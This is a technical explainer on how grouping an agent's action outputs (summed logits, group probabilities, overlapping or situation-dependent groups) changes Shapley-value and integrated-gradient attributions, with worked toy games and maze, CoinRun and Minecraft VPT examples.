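# How grouping action outputs changes attribution-based explanations of agent choices

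## What an attribution to an action explains

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of features, such as pixels, sensor readings or words, and computes a number from them. An attribution gives each feature a share of the credit for that number, which is positive if the feature pushed the number up and negative if it pushed it down. Researchers built many of these methods for classifiers and later applied them to agents, which observe a situation and choose an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers on agents that learn from rewards and sorts them by what they explain: the agent's policy as a whole, a sequence of its interactions with the environment, or one choice of action in one situation. Attribution to an action explains a single choice.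 A typical question is which objects on the screen made a game-playing agent move left.

"Moving left" is often more than one output of the network, though. A keyboard agent may have several key combinations that all move left. To explain them all at once, an analyst has to combine their outputs into a single number before applying any attribution method. How the analyst combines them can change which feature ranks highest, even with only three outputs and two features.

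### Logits, softmax and a three-output agent

A policy gives, for each situation, the probabilities with which the agent picks its outputs. In a policy network, a neural network computes these probabilities. Its final action layer has one entry per output, and the raw score of output $a$ is its logit $z_a$, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

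An invented game agent has three outputs. Output 1 presses the left key, output 2 presses the left key and a second button that does nothing in this game, and output 3 presses the right key. In one situation, their logits are 2, −1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 0.37 and 1.00, which sum to 8.76, so the agent presses the left key alone with probability 0.844, the left key and the idle button with probability 0.042, and the right key with probability 0.114.

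The softmax depends only on differences between logits. If the network added 5 to all three logits, every exponential would grow by a factor of $e^5$, which would cancel, and the agent would behave as before. The difference between two logits has a fixed meaning because it equals the log of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities, $z_a - z_b = \ln(\pi_a/\pi_b)$.

To explain the agent's choice we also need to know what it saw. Let $c$ be 1 if there is a coin on the left and 0 otherwise, let $m$ be 1 if there is a monster on the right and 0 otherwise, and let the network compute

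$$z_1 = c + m, \qquad z_2 = c - 2m, \qquad z_3 = 0.$$

When the coin and monster are both present, the logits are 2, −1 and 0. Real networks have thousands of features, and their logits are far from linear in those features. The simple formulas here let readers check the arithmetic by hand, and the softmax alone adds enough nonlinearity.

### Dividing a difference

An attribution method needs a target $T$, which is a single number computed from the network's outputs, an input $x$ with $n$ features, and a baseline $x'$ to compare the input with. It returns one number $\phi_i$ per feature, and these numbers divide the difference

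$$T(x) - T(x').$$

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier, they use a black image. For the game agent, a natural baseline is a screen with neither coin nor monster, where all three logits are 0 and every output has probability 1/3.

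An attribution depends on the baseline against which the input is compared. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an example where the target is the product $x_1 x_2$ and the input is (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. Against (1, 0), the second feature receives all the credit because it is the only one that changed. Both attributions are correct for their baselines. Setting every feature to zero is a popular default, but it can be a poor one because zero may have no particular meaning. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zero baseline can give counterintuitive credits even in a linear model with features such as height, weight and gender.

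### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where players jointly produce a payoff and want to split it. Here the features are the players. Write $N$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the payoff when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

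The bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in payoff when it joins the features already present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all $n$ features join in random order. So the Shapley value is the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders.

A network cannot run with a feature missing, so "only the features in $S$ are present" needs a definition. The simplest choice is to set the absent features to their baseline values, so $v(S) = T(x_S, x'_{N \setminus S})$. If the target is the probability $\pi_1$ of pressing the left key alone, its value is 0.333 with neither object on the screen, 0.422 with only the coin, 0.705 with only the monster, and 0.844 with both. The coin adds 0.089 if it is added first and 0.138 if it is added second, so it receives the average, 0.114. The monster adds 0.372 or 0.421 and receives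 0.397. Up to rounding, the two credits sum to the rise of 0.51 from baseline to input.

Other ways of removing a feature average over many replacement values. Marginal removal draws the absent features from the data without regard to the features that remain, which can produce situations that never occur. Conditional removal averages the target over situations that match the remaining features, which keeps the combinations realistic but can credit a feature that the target ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, construct a target that equals $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. In their data, the value 5 occurs only in the example under study, where both features have it, so knowing either feature is enough to determine that the target is 25. The target averages about 2.5 over the data, and conditional removal divides the difference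 of 22.5 equally between the two features, so $x$ receives 11.25.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) mainly use conditional removal for agents. The payoff is the probability of one action, averaged over the situations that the agent meets when it follows its own policy and that match the features still known. Of all policies that see only those features, this average has the lowest mean squared error relative to the original policy. They also show how much the choice of removal method can affect the Shapley values. In their example, two vehicles reach a junction where a sign gives a direction and a distance, and both turn right with certainty when they can see the whole sign. If the direction is hidden, vehicle A picks a way at random, while vehicle B still turns right as long as it can read the distance.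 The Shapley values for turning right are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance in vehicle A, and 0.25 for each in vehicle B.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the target with respect to a feature measures how fast the target changes when the feature changes slightly. On its own, the gradient makes a poor attribution because a network's response can flatten out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ would get no credit even though it is the only feature and raised the output from 0 to 1.

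Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

Here all features move together from their baseline values to their actual ones, rather than each being either present or absent. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every feature is halfway between its baseline and actual values. For an image against a black baseline, the intermediate inputs are darker copies of the image. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line is close enough to the integral, and an analyst can check that the credits add up to $T(x) - T(x')$.

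In the game example, the logits on this line are $2\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0. The chain rule gives the gradient of a softmax probability as

$$\frac{\partial \pi_a}{\partial x_i} = \pi_a \Bigl( \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i} - \sum_b \pi_b \frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_i} \Bigr),$$

so the gradient of $\pi_1$ is $\pi_1 \pi_3$ for the coin and $\pi_1(1 - \pi_1 + 2\pi_2)$ for the monster. Integrating numerically from 0 to 1 gives the coin 0.130 and the monster 0.380, close to the Shapley values of 0.114 and 0.397 but not equal to them. For the logit $z_1$, which is linear in the features, the methods agree exactly and give 1 to each.

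Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree badly. Suppose the target is the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Then $x_1$ is the smaller one along the whole line between them, so integrated gradients gives it the entire change of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because whichever feature is added second produces the entire change. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", and I see no way to avoid that conclusion. The methods are still closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if we split every feature's change into many small steps and compute Shapley values with the steps as players, the result approaches integrated gradients as the steps shrink, provided the target is smooth.

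### The axioms

There is no list of correct attributions to test a method against, so much of the argument for these methods rests on axioms, which are properties that a reasonable division of credit should have. Five axioms matter for grouped actions. In what follows, $\phi_i(T)$ is the credit of feature $i$ when the target is $T$.

- *Efficiency*, also known as completeness: the credits add up to the whole change, $\sum_i \phi_i(T) = T(x) - T(x')$.
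- *Linearity*: the credits for a weighted sum of targets are the weighted sums of the credits, $\phi_i(aT + bU) = a\,\phi_i(T) + b\,\phi_i(U)$.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes the target, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $\phi_i(T) = \phi_j(T)$.
- *Null player*, also known as dummy or sensitivity(b): if the target does not depend on feature $i$, then $\phi_i(T) = 0$.
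- *Implementation invariance*: if $T_1(x) = T_2(x)$ for every input $x$, then $\phi_i(T_1) = \phi_i(T_2)$, however differently the two networks compute the number.

Integrated gradients satisfies all five wherever the integral exists. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives short proofs of four of them. Efficiency is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along the line from baseline to input. Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear. A feature without influence gets zero attribution because its gradient is zero everywhere. Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions because the gradient depends only on the function. Symmetry holds because two interchangeable features with equal baselines and equal inputs stay equal along the straight line. The integral can fail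 to exist. For example, if the function returns the larger of two features, the line from baseline (0, 0) to input (1, 1) runs along the crease where the function has no gradient.

With a single baseline, the Shapley value also satisfies all five. In any one order of joining, the marginal contributions sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, and averaging over orders preserves this sum, which gives efficiency. Conditional removal is the exception because its payoff depends on the data as well as on the target.

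| Axiom | Shapley value, single baseline | Shapley value, conditional removal | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes, measured from the target's average | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes, with the features held fixed | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | not always | yes |
| Null player | yes | no | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes |

The linearity entry for conditional removal disagrees with Sundararajan and Najmi, who report that linearity fails. Their counterexample adds the target $x$ to the target $y^2$ from above, but treats each target as a function of one feature and the sum as a function of both. If all three are treated as functions of both features, $y$ receives 11.25 from $y^2$, 2 from $x$, and 13.25 from the sum, as linearity requires. Linearity matters later because several ways of combining outputs are weighted sums.

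Whether two agent networks count as the same function under the implementation invariance axiom depends on the target. Networks with identical action probabilities can have different logits, so they count as the same function if the target is a probability but not if it is a logit. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two popular methods that pass a score backwards through the network layer by layer, break the axiom even when the target is the same.

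Theorems that single out one attribution method also need careful interpretation. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies the efficiency, linearity, symmetry and null-player axioms for the payoff $v$, but these axioms do not specify how to remove a feature. The 2017 uniqueness claim for integrated gradients had counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired it by adding axioms, such as one requiring that a feature's unit of measurement not affect its credit. All of these theorems assume that the target has already been chosen.

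### One number at a time

The formulas require $T(x)$ to be a single number. Under efficiency, the attributions divide up a single difference in $T$, and integrating the gradient along a line gives a single change in $T$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state that they consider one output of a model, such as one entry of a probability vector. Sarpong and Commey use the logit of one class, and Beechey and colleagues use the probability of one action. With a classifier, analysts rarely notice that they are choosing an output, because they usually want to know about the class that the model predicted.

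An agent with $K$ outputs and $n$ features therefore has $K$ separate attributions, which form a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each output. The game agent has one column for the left key alone and another for the left key with the idle button, but no column for "left" in general.

Even for one output, the attribution depends on the scale of the target. With $z_1$ as the target, the coin and the monster get equal credit, but with $\pi_1$ the monster gets more than three times as much as the coin. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises the same issue for logistic regression, where one can explain the log-odds, the probability or the yes-or-no decision. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the ranking of important features differs between the log-odds and the probability of the same model, as expected given the nonlinear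 map between them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires all methods within a comparison to explain the same function, because otherwise a disagreement could come from the targets rather than the quality of the methods.

There are more quantities to choose from when explaining a group of outputs than when explaining a single output. Let $G$ be the action group "left", which contains outputs 1 and 2, and let $H$ be the group "right", which contains output 3. Let $P_G$ be the total probability of the outputs in $G$. These are the main candidates, with their values in the game example.

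| Target | Definition | At the baseline | At the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logit | $z_a$ for a chosen output, here $z_1$ | 0 | 2 |
| Summed logits | $\sum_{a \in G} z_a$ | 0 | 1 |
| Group probability | $P_G = \sum_{a \in G} \pi_a$ | 0.667 | 0.886 |
| Group log-odds | $\ln \bigl( P_G / (1 - P_G) \bigr)$ | 0.693 | 2.049 |
| Balance | mean logit in $G$ minus mean logit in $H$ | 0 | 0.5 |

By linearity, an analyst who has the grid's column for every logit can add the columns to get the attribution of the summed logits, or add and subtract them with the right weights to get the attribution of the balance. Adding the columns for the probabilities likewise gives the attribution of the group probability. The group log-odds is a nonlinear function of the outputs, so its attribution generally has to be computed separately.

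### Grouping features and grouping outputs

In explanations of agents, "grouping" can mean merging features or merging outputs. Merging features, such as treating all the pixels of the coin as one feature that receives one credit, combines rows of the grid and, in game terms, changes who the players are. Merging outputs, such as treating two key combinations as one action to explain, combines columns and changes the payoff the players divide.

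Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist has separate items for the scalar output being explained and for the definition and grouping of the features. To investigate a disagreement between methods, they advise first checking that the methods match on both. Game theory has well-developed tools for players who act in blocs, including the Owen value, which extends the Shapley value to sets of players who join one after another. These tools can be applied to features, but they take the output being explained as given.

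In the game example, merging features and merging outputs have different effects. If the target is $\pi_1$ and we merge the coin and the monster into one feature, "objects on the screen", that feature gets all of the 0.51 the two had shared, and the total to divide doesn't change. If we instead keep the features separate and merge outputs 1 and 2, with the group probability as the target, the total becomes the rise in the probability of going left at all, from 0.667 to 0.886. The Shapley value gives 0.162 of that rise to the coin and 0.057 to the monster, whereas for the left key alone it gave 0.114 to the coin and 0.397 to the monster. The order of importance reverses even though the network, situation, baseline and method are the same. This happens because the monster mostly moves probability from left with the idle button to left without it, which doesn't change the group probability.

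## Deciding which outputs form a group

Merging the two "left" outputs of the game agent was easy because the second button does nothing in that game. With a real agent, an analyst has to find out such things first, and then decide whether to go on merging outputs that differ in some ways but fit the same description. The work has four steps:

1. List every output in the final action layer, including those that look useless.
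2. Find out what each output does in the environment.
3. Merge the outputs that have the same effect.
4. Decide whether the question calls for larger groups, such as every output that moves in one direction, presses one key or leads to one consequence.

Two careful analysts should agree on the first three steps, which concern facts about the environment. They can reasonably disagree about the fourth.

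### Testing for the same effect

"The same effect" has a standard definition. Let $s$ be the state of the environment, $R(s,a)$ the reward for output $a$ in that state, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$. Outputs $a$ and $b$ have the same effect in $s$ if

$$R(s,a) = R(s,b) \quad\text{and}\quad P(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,b) \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

Planning researchers use this test to avoid searching the same future twice. *Investigating Intra-Abstraction Policies For Non-exact Abstraction Algorithms* (2025) works through a five-state example using a framework called ASAP. The first pass merges actions that have the same reward and lead to the same next state. States that now offer the same merged actions are then grouped, so the next pass can merge actions that lead to different states in the same group. This repeats until nothing changes.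 For an explanation, it is usually best to stop after the first pass, because later passes merge actions that lead to different places if the same rewards are available from there on, and somebody may have asked about that difference.

If a simulator can save and restore its state, the analyst can run each output from the same saved state, with the same random numbers, and compare the results. This has to be repeated from many states, because two outputs can have the same effect in one state and different effects in another. If they differ in a fraction $p$ of states, they will look identical in all $n$ randomly chosen states with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$, a test on 100 states misses the difference 37% of the time, and about 300 states are needed to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The sample also has to include unusual states, such as those with an open menu, which an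 agent may rarely visit.

### A maze network with fifteen outputs

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. The maze allows five actions, but the network has 15 outputs because the people who trained it used one architecture for all their games. The table gives the number of outputs for each action, and the action's probability if all 15 outputs were equally likely.

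| Action in the maze | Outputs | Probability under an even choice |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 0.200 |
| Right | 3 | 0.200 |
| Up | 1 | 0.067 |
| Down | 1 | 0.067 |
| Nothing | 7 | 0.467 |

The researchers added the probabilities of the outputs within each action. The agent picks exactly one output at a time, so the sum over the three "left" outputs is the probability that it chooses to go left.

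To draw the policy on a map of the maze, they then merged the outputs further by direction. The arrow on each square has a horizontal part, the probability of right minus that of left, and a vertical part, the probability of up minus that of down. This makes the maps easy to read but loses information, because five probabilities that sum to one have four degrees of freedom and the arrow has two. For example, an arrow of zero length can mean that the mouse is certain to stay put or equally likely to go left and right.

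Answering the study's main question requires grouping outputs by consequence. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They therefore looked at decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. On such a square, the useful groups are the outputs that lead to the cheese, those that lead to the corner, and the rest.

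Which outputs belong to the cheese group depends on the maze. The group has three members if the path to the cheese goes left, but only one if it goes up. If the agent chose uniformly at random among its outputs, its probability of heading for the cheese would be 0.2 in the first maze and 0.067 in the second. An analyst comparing attributions across mazes could mistake this difference in group size for a difference in the agent's tendency to head for the cheese.

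### Diagonals and overlapping groups

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and traps to reach a coin at the end of the level. One well-studied CoinRun agent has nine outputs: left, right, up, down, up-left, up-right, and three buttons, A, B and C, that do nothing. The game originally had one do-nothing action, and its developers introduced the others when they added buttons for use in other games.

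Merging A, B and C leaves seven distinct actions. Testing whether actions have equal effects requires comparing more than the next frame. In this game, pressing up makes the agent jump only after the next output that is not up, so an analyst who compared single frames could easily put "up" in the same group as A, B and C.

For many questions, seven actions are still too many. Someone who asks why the agent jumped wants "up", "up-left" and "up-right" grouped together, and someone who asks why it went left wants "left" and "up-left" grouped. Each diagonal action combines the effects of its two directions, so "up-left" belongs to both groups.

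Groups that overlap like this don't form a partition, which is a division that puts every output into exactly one group. If $k_a$ is the number of groups that contain output $a$, the group probabilities add up to

$$\sum_G P_G = \sum_a k_a \pi_a.$$

In a partition, each output $a$ belongs to exactly one group, so every $k_a$ is 1 and the group probabilities sum to 1. In CoinRun, with groups for up, down, left, right and nothing, the diagonals count twice. If all nine outputs are equally likely, the groups have probabilities 3/9, 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 3/9, which sum to 11/9.

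The overlap also affects the attributions. With a partition, the group probabilities always sum to 1, so no feature can change their sum. By linearity and the null-player axiom, each feature's credits across the groups must then sum to zero. In the three-output game, the coin's credit of 0.162 for going left comes with a credit of −0.162 for going right. With overlapping groups, a feature's credits need not sum to zero. Suppose that an enemy ahead makes the CoinRun agent jump over it, and that this only moves 0.3 of probability from "right" to "up-right". The "up" group gains 0.3, while the "right" group is unchanged because it contains both outputs. This will confuse a reader who takes the credits for shares of one decision, since no group has a loss that offsets the gain.

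The analyst can avoid this by keeping the diagonals as separate actions, but then has more groups to explain. Another option is to partition the outputs once per axis. Horizontally, the CoinRun agent goes left (two outputs), right (two) or neither (five). Vertically, it presses up (three), down (one) or neither (five). The groups on each axis total 1, and each axis is explained separately. Assigning half of each diagonal to each of its directions would also restore the total, but this option has little to recommend it because half of "up-left" isn't an action the agent can take.

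### Single keys and whole combinations in Minecraft

The overlap is much larger for agents that press several keys at once. VPT, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from videos of human players, controls 20 buttons and a mouse. It would need about 120 million outputs to have one for every combination of buttons and mouse movements, according to *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022).

The designers reduced this number by using the fact that some keys cancel each other. Forward and back, left and right, and sprint and sneak each give three possibilities: one key, the other, or neither. The nine keys that select an item give ten, counting none of them. Use, drop, attack and jump are each on or off, and so is mouse movement. The inventory key excludes everything else and adds one output. The number of joint outputs is therefore

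$$3^3 \times 10 \times 2^4 \times 2 + 1 = 8641.$$

The paper prints the result as 8461, but its formula gives 8641, so two digits appear to be swapped. When the mouse moves, a separate layer with 121 outputs determines where. The probability of turning left is therefore the probability that the mouse moves times the total probability that this layer assigns to leftward movements.

An analyst can explain a single key, a whole combination or something in between. The groups differ enormously in size:

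| Group | Outputs |
|---|---|
| With attack | 4,320 |
| Without attack | 4,321 |
| With forward | 2,880 |
| With forward and attack | 1,440 |
| Forward and attack, no other key, mouse still | 1 |

Grouping by key gives 20 yes-or-no questions in place of 8,641 outputs, and people already think about the game in terms of keys, but it loses the connections between keys. VPT's designers had the same problem with an early version of the network, which chose each key independently. Suppose that in some situation human players either move forward and attack, or move left and drop an item, each half the time. A network that chooses keys independently can at best press each of the four keys with probability 0.5, which gives each of the 16 possible combinations, including pressing none of the four, a probability of 1/16. The paper reports that the version with independent keys did nothing far more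 often than the version that chose keys jointly, although the training data for both contained no frames in which the player did nothing.

Grouping by key cannot distinguish the human players in this example from the independent version, because every key has probability 0.5 in both. Attributions for individual keys can miss changes in behaviour for the same reason. If seeing a tree made an agent switch from the example's two combinations to "forward and drop" and "left and attack", half the time each, all four key probabilities would stay at 0.5. The tree would get no credit for any key, even though it had changed every combination the agent pressed. Explaining whole combinations would reveal the change, but with thousands of outputs, most combinations have tiny probabilities, and explaining one may reveal little about the agent's general behaviour. When two keys matter together, a group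 such as "forward and attack" is a sensible compromise.

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined VPT largely through the attack key. They found that the agent often gave attack a probability above 99.99% when it faced a tree. They also found that it mistook a villager standing under leaves for a tree, and punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes. The attack key suits this case well because it hardly matters which other keys the agent holds down while punching. But the agent uses the same key to chop wood, dig and kill villagers. When the researchers blocked every attack that the agent gave less than 99% probability, it left the villager alone but later got stuck trying to dig through grass. To explain attacks on villagers specifically, an analyst has to consider the agent's target as well as the key.

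Some interfaces already group related keys. MineDojo's *Action Space* documents another Minecraft interface for training agents, with one dimension for forward and backward, another for left and right, and a third for jumping, sneaking and sprinting. Each dimension has its own "no-op" entry. If a network has a separate output layer for each dimension, "forward" is a single output and needs no merging. But MineDojo also suggests choosing the dimensions one after another. The probability of a later choice can then depend on the earlier ones, so its overall probability is an average over those earlier choices.

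### Equivalence that holds only in some situations

In many platform games, the jump key does nothing in mid-air, so "left" and "jump left" are the same action in the air but different actions on the ground. In a maze, going left against a wall has the same effect as doing nothing. VPT's keys change their function whenever a menu opens. The attack button then picks up a stack of items, and the mouse moves a cursor instead of the camera. The sequence of inputs can also matter, because double-clicking the attack button gathers all items of one kind.

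The formal theory of action equivalence allows two outputs to belong together in one state but not in another, because each state has its own action map. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a homomorphism between decision processes as a map $\sigma$ from states to simplified states and, for each state $s$, a separate map $\alpha_s$ from the actions available there to simplified actions. Two outputs $a$ and $b$ belong together in state $s$ if $\alpha_s(a) = \alpha_s(b)$. The definition can also match different actions across states, such as "left" in a room and "right" in its mirror image.

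Learned groupings can also fail to carry over from one state to another. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) studies policies that turn a random seed and an observation into a short sequence of actions, or chunk. Many seeds give the same chunk, so the method compares chunks rather than seeds. In one variant, a model learns a discrete code for each kind of behaviour from demonstrations. Each code describes an effect relative to the state in which the model learned it, and the same code rarely reproduces the same skill in other states. An analyst who uses learned codes as action groups would have to check them in the state being explained.

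For each explanation, the analyst should choose the group that fits the situation under study and use it for the baseline and every altered input the method evaluates. Changing the group between inputs can ruin the attribution. Suppose the second button in the three-output game throws a stone when a monster is on the screen and does nothing otherwise. On the baseline screen, which has no monster, outputs 1 and 2 both mean "go left without throwing", and their total probability is 0.667. In the situation under study, only output 1 has that meaning, and its probability is 0.844. If the group changes with the input, the target rises by 0.177.

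Integrated gradients also evaluates inputs with half a monster, which the rules of the game don't cover. If the analyst drops output 2 from the group at the halfway point, the target suddenly falls by 0.140, the probability of output 2 there. The gradient doesn't include this drop, so the credits add up to 0.317 instead of the actual change of 0.177. With the group fixed as output 1 alone, the credits again sum to the actual change, which is 0.51.

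Grouping is harder when attributions are compared across situations. Groups chosen separately for each situation are accurate, but averaging their attributions mixes explanations of different choices. The cautious solution is to merge only outputs that have the same effect in every situation being compared. In a platform game, this keeps "left" and "jump left" separate because they differ on the ground, even though they have the same effect in mid-air.

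### The outputs that do nothing

Seven of the maze network's 15 outputs leave the mouse where it is. Merging them is correct, since the choice among them makes no difference to the maze. But a network that gave all 15 outputs equal probability would then do nothing 47% of the time, seven times as often as it would go up. Measured from that baseline, the probability of doing nothing can rise by at most 0.53, while the probability of going up can rise by 0.93. The credits for the two actions therefore start from very different probabilities because of how the output layer is designed.

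Leaving the group out and explaining the probability of going left given that the agent moves, $P_{\text{left}}/(1 - P_{\text{nothing}})$, answers a different question from explaining the plain probability of going left. Suppose the agent goes left with probability 0.4, does nothing with probability 0.3 and moves some other way with probability 0.3, so that its probability of going left given that it moves is 0.57. If a feature halves the probability of every movement, the plain probability of going left falls to 0.2, but the conditional one stays at 0.57. The whole drop in the plain probability is therefore attributed to the feature, but an explanation of the conditional probability gives the feature no attribution.

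Leaving out the do-nothing group is reasonable in a maze where waiting only delays the agent and the question is which direction it chose. In Minecraft, waiting is often a real choice. Doing nothing accounts for 35% of human players' actions, and the VPT paper lists waiting for something in the game to finish as one reason. An explanation of why an agent did not act should therefore include that option.

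### Meaning, effect or correlation

An analyst can group outputs by their intended meaning, by their measured effects, or by how similarly their logits behave. Grouping by meaning requires only the documentation, keeps groups stable across situations, and matches the words people use in their questions. But names can mislead. CoinRun's A, B and C look like three different buttons, and a reader can't tell from the word "attack" that the same button moves items in a menu.

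Measuring effects catches such errors, but the grouping depends on which effects the analyst measures. *AUPO* (2025) presents a planning algorithm that simulates random play after each action and compares the distributions of reward at each later step. It treats two actions as equivalent until one of these comparisons shows a difference. In one example, an agent looks after a network of computers and can reboot one of them or idle. Idling is easy to distinguish from rebooting because every reboot reduces the reward. Rebooting one running outer computer yields the same rewards as rebooting another, so the algorithm groups those two actions.

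Merging interchangeable machines is sensible for a planner, which loses nothing by treating them alike. But it prevents an analyst from explaining why the agent rebooted the payroll server and left the mail server running. Comparing only rewards will also miss any side effect that the reward leaves out. For explanations, outputs should therefore stay separate until there is evidence for merging them, which reverses the planner's default. Merging too much may lose a planner some reward, but in an explanation it may hide the difference that the reader cares about.

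Grouping outputs by correlation doesn't require a simulator. The analyst runs the network on many observations and groups outputs whose logits rise and fall together. But logits can move together for reasons that have nothing to do with actions. *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a study of an agent that can go forward, turn left or turn right in a grid world, found that the logits for left and right correlate heavily. Grouping by correlation would have merged these two opposite turns. They may move together because both are alternatives to going forward. Raw logits can also correlate because of a shift common to all of them, which has no effect on the policy. If that shift varies a lot between situations, all the logits will correlate strongly, whatever the agent does.

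Subtracting the mean logit in each situation removes this common shift, but it doesn't make the method reliable. In the three-output game, suppose the coin and the monster each appear half the time, independently. The logits of outputs 1 and 2, which do the same thing, have a correlation of −0.32. After subtracting the mean, their correlation falls to −0.90, and the only positive correlation, 0.22, is between output 1 and output 3, which goes right.

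This can easily happen in trained agents too. If two outputs have the same effect, the reward doesn't depend on how the agent divides probability between them, so training for reward doesn't push the agent to treat them alike. Correlation is a poor way to choose groups, though it measures something about the network that the other two approaches don't. It makes more sense to merge duplicates by measured effect, use meaning to decide on any larger groups, and then check how the logits within each group respond to the features. If a feature moves them in opposite directions, as the monster does with outputs 1 and 2, the feature's credit depends heavily on how the analyst combines them.

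## What summed logits measure and where they mislead

The simplest way to explain a group of outputs is to add up their logits and divide the total among the features. This takes almost no extra work, and the arithmetic is exact. But summed logits can change when the agent's behaviour doesn't, and they count an action once for every output that performs it. Either fault can give a feature negative credit for a choice it makes more likely.

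### A maze agent with three ways to go left

An invented maze agent has four outputs. L1, L2 and L3 all move left, and U moves up. Let $c$ be 1 if there is cheese on the left and 0 otherwise, let $w$ be 1 if there is a wall on the right and 0 otherwise, and let the logits be

$$z_{L1} = 3c, \qquad z_{L2} = z_{L3} = -2c + w, \qquad z_U = 0.$$

In the baseline, which has neither cheese nor wall, all four logits are 0 and each output has probability 0.25, so the agent goes left with probability 0.75. Adding only the cheese raises L1 to 3 and lowers L2 and L3 to −2. The exponentials become 20.09, 0.14, 0.14 and 1, and the probability of going left rises to 0.953. Cheese therefore makes this agent more likely to go left, and much more likely to do so through L1.

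The situation to explain has both the cheese and the wall. Because the logits are linear in the features, integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a single baseline give the same credits, and each feature's credit is its coefficient.

| Output | Cheese | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 0 |
| L2 | −2 | 1 |
| L3 | −2 | 1 |
| U | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the three left outputs | −1 | 2 |

An analyst who relied on the last row would report that the agent goes left because of the wall and despite the cheese.

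### One stored table for every grouping

The last row is the sum of the three rows for the left outputs. This holds for any network, because both methods satisfy linearity. Applying that axiom to one output after another gives, for any fixed weights $\lambda_a$,

$$\phi_i\Bigl(\sum_a \lambda_a z_a\Bigr) = \sum_a \lambda_a\, \phi_i(z_a).$$

Summing a group's logits sets the weights to 1 for its members and 0 for all other outputs. Averaging them sets the members' weights to $1/|G|$, where $|G|$ is the number of outputs in the group. If an analyst stores the credits for every output, the analyst or a reviewer can therefore try a different grouping later by changing the weights, without running the network again.

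All entries in the table must come from the same input, baseline and removal method. If the analyst estimates Shapley values by sampling, the outputs should also share the same random draws, or the sums will hold only up to sampling noise.

The table must also keep its negative entries. Grad-CAM, a popular method for highlighting the regions of an image that matter to a classifier, sets negative regions to zero as its last step. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues that the map before this step is the real explanation, since some regions count against the prediction. Setting negative values to zero also breaks additivity for grouped outputs. If we do this to the maze table before adding, the cheese's attribution for going left is 3 instead of −1. If we take absolute values first, as some evaluations of gradient methods do, it is 7.

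Building the table can take a lot of computation. Shapley estimates come from running the network on altered inputs, and each run produces every logit at once, so the whole table takes little more computation than one row. Integrated gradients usually requires a separate gradient computation for each output at each point on the path. For the Minecraft agent with 8,641 joint outputs, a path of 50 points would require about 432,000 gradient computations, compared with 50 for a summed target chosen in advance.

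### The shift problem

Suppose that a second network adds the same amount $\delta(x)$ to every logit, where $\delta$ may depend on the features. The common factor $e^{\delta(x)}$ cancels in the softmax, just as it does for a constant, so the second network behaves exactly like the first in every situation. But its summed logits are different:

$$\sum_{a \in G} \bigl(z_a + \delta(x)\bigr) = \sum_{a \in G} z_a + |G|\,\delta(x).$$

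By linearity, the credit of feature $i$ changes by $|G|\,\phi_i(\delta)$.

In the maze example, setting $\delta = c$ changes the sum of the left logits from $-c + 2w$ to $2c + 2w$. This raises the credit for cheese from −1 to +2, equal to the wall's, even though the two agents behave identically.

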